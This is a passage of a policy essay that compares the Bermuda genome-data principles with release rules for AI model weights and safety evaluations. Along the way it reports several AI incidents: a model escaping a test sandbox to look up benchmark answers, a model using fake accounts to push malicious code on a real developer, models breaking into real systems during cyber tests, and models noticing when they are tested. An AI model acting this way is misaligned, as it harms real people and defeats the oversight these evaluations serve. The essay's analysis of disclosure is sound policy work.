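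Critics can reply that most people do not need a model's weights to benefit from it, because they can pay to use it over the internet. Even with open weights, they would often still have to do that. In the 1990s a biologist with an internet connection could use the HGP's sequence the night it was released. By contrast, few users have the computers to run Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times the number of bases in the human genome. Most will rent it from a hosting company, so they can choose a supplier but will still largely depend on one.

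Two of the original reasons for the Bermuda rule also apply poorly to model weights. The first was coordination among the HGP's centres, which divided the genome between them. AI developers each train complete models that do much the same job. Releasing one model's weights avoids duplicate work only if a competitor then decides not to train its own, and a company that earns its revenue from its own model is unlikely to decide that.

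The second was finding errors. Outsiders can find faults in an open model. But an HGP centre could replace a faulty assembly with a better one in the same database, while a developer that fixes a model can't update the copies people have downloaded. Outsiders also usually can't trace a fault to its source, because most developers don't release their training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some exceptions, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, which come with their training data and code.

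Weights also lose their value faster than DNA sequence data. The reference sequence was still useful years after the HGP released it, but a new open model may match a closed one within months. Speed therefore matters more for weights, because a model released after two years will interest historians and some safety researchers, but few people who want to build something with it. Early release also costs the developer more, because it takes away much of the short period in which customers would pay extra for the model.

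The first premise is true, then, but it supports occasional release of good models more than it supports everybody releasing everything.

### Whether release prevents private control

There is only one human genome to sequence, so once the HGP had published a stretch of it, no company could stop others from reading it. But each AI developer makes its own models, so Anthropic can still keep the weights of Fable private when Moonshot releases Kimi.

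The patent argument fails for the same reason. Prior art can defeat a patent, but a closed developer relies mainly on keeping its weights secret, and its rivals' publications don't make those weights public.

Open weights can still limit a closed company's power over its customers by giving them an alternative. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and compete on price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting fear among investors that models will become interchangeable, with thin profit margins.

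AI Frontiers argues for openness at the frontier as a way to avoid dependence on a few companies. If AI becomes necessary for most work and only closed models are good enough, it argues, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent AI from companies whose products they cannot inspect or change, a situation it calls "digital feudalism".

The best argument for a commitment in advance is probably that companies change their minds about openness, and a commitment would matter most when a developer no longer wanted to keep it. The obvious objection is that customers already have an open model about three months behind without a rule, but they have it because several companies currently find openness useful. Meta was once the best-known American champion of open models. In 2025 it delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. Collins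 warned Congress that Celera's needs could change, and the same warning applies equally to Moonshot.

Such a commitment would still let closed companies use what open ones release, as Celera used the HGP's data. A closed developer can study DeepSeek's models, use whatever helps and publish nothing. Early release by some developers therefore limits private control over abilities that open models have reached, but not over more advanced ones.

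### Whether the benefits exceed the harms

Advocates of open weights don't usually claim that release is harmless. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. It points out that others besides developers can guard against misuse. Banks can block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix security holes, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers. On this view, restricting a general-purpose technology because of speculative risks would do certain harm to prevent harm that might never happen.

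That is a reasonable position, and it has some support from the pathogen genomes that stayed public for decades without a known attack. But the piece also relied on the claim that, as of August 2025, even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The advantage no longer looks negligible, at least for hacking. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated two closed models and found some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

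AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, got as far as a closed model less than seven months older. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models.

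These results show that the skill needed for an attack is becoming easier to obtain, which weakens the kind of protection that the 2004 committee on pathogen genomes relied on. But no one was defending the simulated network, so the results don't establish that an open model could break into a well-protected company.

People who download a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger. Kimi K3's weights were already public in August 2026, when the model drew scrutiny for escaping a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

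The third premise is plausible for most models that developers have released so far, but that is not enough to support a release schedule. A developer would have to promise to release its next model before knowing what the model can do. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps it saw in April. If one model in fifty were too dangerous to release, the schedule would still require the developer to release it.

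### Whether developers can cover their costs

The HGP's funders paid for the sequence before its release, so centres did not need to sell their data to pay their staff. Most leading AI developers spend first and hope to earn the money back from customers.

Several of them still find that releasing weights helps their business. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights let the model spread on other companies' machines. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can profit when people run Ergo without charging for the model.

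Customers may also keep paying for the developer's own service when the weights are free. Huxiu reports that Zhipu, which still releases a model under the MIT licence, raised its prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026 while use of its service grew by 400 percent. Openness did not prevent this growth, but demand for AI was growing quickly in general, so it is hard to know how much openness helped or hurt.

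Licence fees could become another source of income. Goldman Sachs predicted that Chinese developers would charge cloud platforms for hosting their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot has held talks with companies including Microsoft about taking up to 30 percent of the revenue. But these talks had not produced significant confirmed income by August 2026, and many smaller hosts earn too little to owe anything. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025.

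None of this helps much with a company that earns most of its money by selling access to the best model. Its customers pay more because they can't get it elsewhere. Even AI Frontiers concedes that training frontier models takes immense capital, and that perhaps only companies with other profitable businesses will give them away, possibly only for a time.

Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the developer. A government could make it true by paying for training in advance, as the HGP's funders did with sequencing. Coral's proposal for a public model would do this. The public would then have one open model, but private developers could continue as before, much as Celera did.

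### Four designs for a release rule

A rule for weights would not have to copy Bermuda's preference for daily release. Here are four designs, from the most open to the least.

| Design | Who can download the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Everyone, at launch | No time to prepare defences |
| Release after a fixed delay | Everyone, on a date known in advance | The date arrives whatever the model can do |
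| Release after safety tests | Everyone, once measured risk is below a threshold | The tests may be wrong, and the date is uncertain |
| Controlled research access | Approved researchers | Little benefit to anyone else, and one leak defeats it |

Immediate release is closest to the Bermuda Principles, and Moonshot comes close to doing this. Immediate release suits small or specialised models that add little to what people can already do. For a frontier model, it ends the developer's exclusive sales and gives no warning to the people who have to defend against misuse.

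A fixed delay resembles the six-month limit in the 1992 guidelines. Developers, customers and security staff could plan around the date. Moonshot has shown on a small scale that a company can announce such a delay and keep to it. Its target was 10 days after launch for Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. The difficulty is deciding when the delay should begin. If it begins when a company first sells a model, the company can use the model privately for months beforehand, or never sell it. If it begins when training ends, outsiders have to rely on the company to report the date accurately.

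Release after safety tests answers the main objection to a schedule, because it lets a developer withhold a dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a version with several tiers, in which most models would remain open. If a frontier model is above a safety threshold but still useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

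Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Developers now set their own standards and reach different conclusions. The proposal's text dates from July 2025. By then, Anthropic had recently flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in the wrong hands, and DeepSeek had released the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure those dangers, so DeepSeek's model may have been safer, but outsiders could not tell without a common test.

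A developer can limit a model's abilities before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want the model to push the limits of what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7 percent, so the released K3.1 Pro did not exceed what an open model could already do on this test.

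But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent a few months earlier. A developer that compares its model only with other open models can justify a steep rise in risk if a rival has already released a comparable model, and each release makes the next one easier to defend. A threshold therefore needs to be based on what a model could help someone do, regardless of what competitors have published. It also requires tests that can detect these capabilities and developers who disclose the results.

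Supporters of openness also complain, fairly, that thresholds let a company that wants to keep its weights private for commercial reasons always find another risk to investigate. Some delegates in Bermuda had a similar suspicion about Japan's quality checks. A rule could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for the developer's tests and having someone else judge the results.

Controlled research access already works for medical data, and *Beyond the Binary* cites the NIH's dbGaP as a model. Similar access to model weights would help safety researchers and others who need to study them closely, but it would not give a small business an alternative supplier. Reviews would have to be much faster than those for genetic data, or an open model might catch up with the requested one before the committee decided. A leak would also be more serious, because one copy of the weights could give everyone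 the whole model, while a copied dbGaP file could expose the people in one study.

### What a delay would change

Suppose that open models match a new closed model after *L* months, and that a rule makes its developer release the weights after *D* months. Outsiders get comparable weights on whichever date comes first:

waiting time = min(*D*, *L*)

The rule speeds up access only if *D* is less than *L*, in which case access comes *L* − *D* months sooner. This equally shortens the time the developer can sell something nobody else can offer and the time others have to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model.

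With the current general lag of 93 days, *L* is about three months. Suppose the model earns $100 million a month until comparable weights are public and $60 million a month afterwards. These amounts are invented for illustration.

| Delay under the rule (*D*) | Access sped up by | Revenue in first six months | Time for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | $360 million | None |
| 1 month | 2 months | $400 million | 1 month |
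| 2 months | 1 month | $440 million | 2 months |
| 3 months | None | $480 million | 3 months |
| 6 months | None | $480 million | 3 months |

In this example, the developer loses nothing under a rule with a six-month delay. Most users gain nothing new either, though researchers could study that particular model. The rule would become more valuable if Moonshot and its competitors stopped releasing weights, because *L* would then grow and the rule would start to have an effect. A developer might accept a rule with a long delay as a kind of insurance for the public, since it would lose little while open competition lasts.

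*D* is hard to choose because *L* keeps changing. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. A rule requiring closed developers to release their weights after 90 days would have brought access forward by 40 days for DeepSeek-R1 and five days for Kimi K3, and would have made no difference for the other two. The rule could also shorten *L*, since open developers could build on the released weights.

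The lag also differs between abilities. If open models are three months behind in general but six or seven months behind in hacking, a four-month rule would not spread general ability any sooner, but it would make the closed model's hacking ability available two or three months early. Most people would want nearly the opposite, which is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities before the release date, or to set a longer delay for models that have them.

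Extra time helps only the defenders who can use it. AISI describes the lag as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A hospital or water company that can't get access to those models, or has nobody to install the fixes, gains much less from a three-month lag than a large software company does.

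Another difference from Bermuda is that defenders need an earliest date for release, whereas the 1996 rule tried to set a latest date because its supporters worried about people withholding data. An earliest date would change very little if only the closed companies agreed to it, because the leading open developer determines how soon everyone else catches up. If Moonshot had waited three months after launching K3.1 Pro to release the weights, instead of 12 days, weights comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 would have become public after 144 days instead of 64, unless another open developer got there first.

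## Whether a similar rule could work for evaluations

A developer can describe what its model does without handing the model over, so a rule about evaluations would require much less of a closed company than a rule about weights. Any plan to release weights after safety tests would need such a rule too.

But an evaluation produces several kinds of material, and a release date that suits the scores may not suit the test questions.

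| Material | What early release gains | What early release can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Customers, governments and defenders learn what a model can do | Readers trust rough numbers too much; rivals learn how close they are |
| Methods | Others can repeat and criticise the test | Some methods are dangerous in themselves, such as a way past a model's safeguards |
| Test questions | Anyone can check what the test really measures | The questions get into training data |
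| Transcripts of the model's behaviour | Readers can see how the model got its result | Private data, trade secrets and working attacks get out |
| Incident records | Other developers can look for the same fault | Attackers may learn of a weakness before anyone has fixed it |
| Outside reviewers' reports | The public gets a second opinion based on private evidence | Confidential details may help rivals |

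### Scores, questions and methods

Scores are the easiest to release early. On 9 June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it described as preliminary. METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had previously solved in METR's testing, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the model's limit.

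Readers tend to drop such qualifications. METR's best-known score, the time horizon, rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision. Some also mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone.

Test questions should be released last. About 34 percent of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on for the time horizon, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Those 64 tasks are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models, though it is unclear how many are among the 97 that METR used. But while questions are secret, outsiders can't see whether they are any good. A developer could give the questions to an outside reviewer while the test is in use and publish them when it retires the test.

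Evaluators can usually publish a test's method much sooner than its questions. Other teams can then use the method to write their own questions, which no model has seen. OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic on why sharing ideas helps: "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone."

### Transcripts and incident records

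On 4 August 2026 the UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a test of its hacking ability. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

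The transcripts showed how the model went about finding the data, where a score would have shown only whether it succeeded. But they also involved real people and a real attempted attack, so someone has to review such material before the public sees it. Anthropic and AISI published longer analyses on 23 October, 80 days after the first report. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had noticed the test.

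Rapid release is more useful for incident records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. It had found them with an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) came out on 9 September, 41 days after the first disclosure.

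The July account was incomplete, and Anthropic said it had chosen a quicker search so it could disclose the incidents sooner. That looks like the right choice, since other developers could start checking their own tests six weeks earlier. The episode is also close to what Sulston and Waterston expected from posting unfinished sequence, because preparing the data for outsiders exposed the mistake.

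### What developers have to publish

The law now requires some disclosure, mostly in summary and mostly when a model goes on sale.

| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Putting a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market | The EU's AI Office gets a full report; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risk |
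| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Deploying a new or substantially changed frontier model | The public gets a summary of a large developer's risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | For incidents, deciding that one has happened | The state, within 72 hours |
| System cards | Developers' custom | Usually the launch of a model | The public |

The EU Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. The Code already has a version of Bermuda's two stages, since a developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

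California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

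None of these rules requires a developer to publish its test questions or transcripts. A larger difference from the Bermuda Principles is when the duty to publish starts. Under the Principles, it started when a centre had assembled a sequence, regardless of how the centre planned to use it. In California, it starts when outsiders get the model, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without telling the public anything. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

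Some developers voluntarily go further and disclose unflattering information. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 disclosed an unreleased model that the company had no plans to sell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also admitted an eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers don't want) from "very low" to "low".

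Voluntary access can also stop. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models.

### Outside reviewers' access and right to publish

Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its work on deception and sabotage for the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026. Such testers usually see a model only briefly and learn little about how the company trains or supervises it.

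In early 2026 METR carried out a more thorough study of AI agents working inside four rival companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the evaluators' conclusions.

That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each let evaluators work inside the company. The OpenAI terms below come from its own announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

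| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each reviewer |
| Veto over publication | None | None; the reviewers publish independently |
| Redaction | Can require it for certain sensitive findings | Can require it for confidential information |
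| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after the work ended | Can request a delay |

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The French site Clubic made it the headline that Anthropic could not silence the evaluators (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed the company's power to redact. Both are accurate, but the power to redact matters more for most readers, because a company that can remove the evidence rarely needs to block a report.

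The effect of OpenAI's right to request a delay depends on the timing. A month's delay makes a large difference to a review of a model that goes on sale the following week, but little difference to a general study of safety practices.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

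METR's conduct so far is a partial answer. It took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it got free use of Anthropic's models. It has also published criticism of the company's work. In May METR (2026) released both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, having first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The point about authority still stands, because a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

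### What redaction can hide

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows what a reader of a public report can miss. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

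The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore reach the same verdict, "low", while placing too much trust in the monitoring. That mistake would become serious once models were more capable, because their abilities would no longer be so limited and safety would depend more on monitoring.

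Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. In November, the terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave it no veto, but the assessment opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The formal terms were therefore a poor guide to how much the public saw. The subject probably mattered more, since the November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which competitors would very much want to know.

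METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of model ability gave 1.9, and the same analysis with every developer's models included gave 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would explain the gap between those two figures. A reader can't choose between these explanations without the evidence behind them.

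The August report had already shown how much the wording of a summary can matter. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant, though still smaller than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

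A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give even the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Anthropic did make one useful concession by letting METR state when something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where the gaps are. It would help if reviewers also said which way the hidden evidence pointed, as Jurkovic and colleagues did about monitoring.

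Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that even good reviewers can replace public evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, so evaluators have to rely on judgment, and two teams can read the same transcripts and disagree, as Anthropic and AISI did. The genome centres, by contrast, could check one another's sequence against an agreed accuracy standard. Until AI evaluators have a similar standard, there is a strong case for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that more people can argue about what it means.

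### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted, describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says they are no immediate threat to the public. It gives almost no other details about them and does not name any algorithm. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

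The newer US standards use algorithms that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. These algorithms rest on different mathematics from the old systems and do not share their weaknesses, so organisations can switch without knowing what those weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders had little other information. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA published a separate notice the same day describing "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The companies neither included nor ruled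 out the kind of mathematics that Bitcoin depends on. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after their statement and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). So a competent body outside the companies had vouched for the claim, although nobody else could check it.

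The case for withholding the method is very strong here, because a usable attack would harm people who had not yet switched, and a working defence already exists. The case for keeping the dates secret permanently seems weaker. They might indicate how difficult the discovery was, but outsiders need them to measure how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone. The companies could publish the dates once most important systems have switched.

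The statement also shows that two fierce competitors can agree on a common text when a finding gives neither an advantage. Their scores on ordinary capability tests are much more commercially sensitive.

### Information in a race

Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The excuse is convenient, since it covers most things a company would like to hide. But there is a serious theoretical argument that openness about capability can make a race more dangerous.

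*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

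Take two teams, with capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and set *e* at 0.5. If each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the other will do, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = 1.
- If each knows only its own, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1.
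- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = (its lead)/*e*, again up to 1.

Suppose A has a capability of 1.2, B has 1.0, and both know this. If A chose full safety, B could win by setting its own safety just under 0.8. B would do so, because it would expect a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting A win. To keep B from overtaking it, A lowers its own safety to 0.4. B would now have to set its safety below 0.2 to win, and it expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing, so it gains nothing by overtaking A. A therefore wins, but its lower safety leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

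| Capabilities | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.2, B 1.0 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| A 0.9, B 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger rises the more teams know about capabilities, including their own. The averages in this example agree, but the second row shows an exception, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the order of the last two columns' averages reverses, with 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both are public. Danger is still lowest in every case when teams know neither capability, but real developers have some knowledge of their own models' abilities.

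In a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager argue that information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the kind of race. Luck can matter, for example. In the 2016 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so two teams that know they are exactly equal cut their safety to zero. If each team's score also gets a random bonus between 0 and 1, with *e* still at 0.5, both choose full safety because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win.

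The 2016 model also has each team choose its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds, in which one strategy is to begin safely and then copy what the rival did in the previous round. A developer can do this only if it can see how careful its rival is. Publishing evidence about precautions may therefore make a race safer even where publishing evidence about capability would make it more dangerous. Evaluations supply both kinds of evidence.

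The effect of publishing evaluations also depends on what rivals already know. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can pay for access and test it, so publishing its scores at launch adds little to the race. Publishing scores for unreleased models, or figures on how fast a company's research is going, would give rivals information they could not easily get otherwise. On this reasoning, Anthropic's redactions covered the kind of information most likely to make a close race worse, though the public needs the same information to judge how fast the danger is growing.

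### A draft rule in two stages

A rule for evaluations could follow Bermuda's pattern, with preliminary results first and checked ones later:

1. The clock starts when a developer first uses a new frontier model for substantial work inside the company, or first gives it to customers, whichever comes earlier.
2. Within seven days, the developer publishes a notice marked "preliminary". It lists which dangerous abilities the developer tested for and which it did not, gives the results in broad bands, and describes the precautions in place.
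3. Within 90 days, the developer publishes a checked report alongside one from an outside reviewer who has seen the unredacted evidence. The reviewer marks every redaction that affects a conclusion and says which way the hidden evidence points.
4. Methods that would help an attacker go to a government safety institute, which sets a date for reviewing whether they can come out. The existence and seriousness of the finding still go in the notice.
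5. Test questions stay private until the developer retires them. Corrections appear next to the original, which stays online.

Seven days is longer than the one day the Bermuda Principles preferred, but evaluators need time to find out whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a fault in the test. Maynard Olson made the same point about sequencing machines. Careful work has taken roughly 90 days. Anthropic needed 41 days to correct its account of the July incidents, and the analyses of AISI's August incident took 80. METR's October review would have missed the 90-day deadline by a week, counting from 15 July, the last day the risk report covered.

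The broad bands are a compromise with the race model, because an exact score would let rivals work out how far behind they are. A notice could instead report, for example, that a model gives significant help with a cyberattack to experts, or to beginners. It would need to describe precautions in more detail, because developers can copy a rival's caution only if they can see it.

The second stage should be labelled "checked", because "finished" would imply too much certainty. Genome centres were approaching a fixed answer, but an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability may not have found the right way to elicit it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" as one of its limitations. The reviewer's report should therefore have room for disagreement with the developer.

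### A dangerous ability in an unreleased model

Suppose a developer starts using a new model for its own research on 1 March. Four days later, tests suggest that the model can guide someone with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. In several transcripts the model appears to detect that it is being tested, so the tests may understate its ability. The closest rival is about two months behind.

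The preliminary notice is due on 8 March. It would state that the model is in the most serious band for biology, that nobody outside has checked the result, and that only a few staff can use the model. The safety institute would get the transcripts. People who want to make a virus would learn that such a model exists but could not get it, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could start checking customers more closely.

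The rival would also learn that it is behind, perhaps only slightly, which is the dangerous case in the 2016 model. It might cut its own testing to catch up. Telling only the government would reduce this risk, but the DNA firms would then hear only if officials chose to tell them. Publishing the notice is probably better, since rivals in this industry often guess each other's progress anyway, and a two-month lead would give defenders little time if they heard about the problem only at launch.

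The outside reviewers have to report by 30 May. They may confirm the result, or find errors in the instructions that would make the virus fail. A false alarm would embarrass the developer and might move share prices, as vague news about cryptography moved bitcoin. The harder outcome is that the reviewers can't tell, because the model behaves differently whenever its input looks like a test. The rule would then require them to publish that uncertainty, and the developer could not cite the checked report as proof that the model was safe.

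Under the draft rule, a developer could avoid publishing an alarming result by never running the virus test. The Bermuda Principles did not have this weakness, because genome centres had to produce sequence to get credit. Listing the untested abilities in the notice helps a little, because customers and officials can ask about them. But the rule would probably also need a minimum set of tests, chosen by someone other than the developer, with enough private questions that nobody could train a model just to pass them.

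## Who could agree to such a rule for AI and enforce it

Somebody would have to choose those tests, and companies that compete hard would have to accept the choice. The genome centres accepted their rule partly because they agreed to it early.

### Agreeing before anyone knows whom a rule will favour

People who agree to a rule before they know whom it will favour have a reason to choose terms they could accept in any position. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this argument in the 1960s to explain how people with conflicting interests could agree on a constitution.

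In February 1996, 99 percent of the human genome was still unsequenced. A centre that voted for daily release might later post a valuable gene for others to exploit, or it might equally find one in another centre's data. But the delegates could foresee some consequences. Sulston and Waterston already released their data quickly, so they knew the rule would require little change from them, and American scientists knew they had a year after publication to apply for a patent at home.

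A made-up example shows how much uncertainty an agreement needs. Suppose a release rule costs whichever company is ahead 5 units of profit and gains every other company 1 unit. A company with probability *p* of being ahead expects to gain

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 5 = 1 − 6*p*

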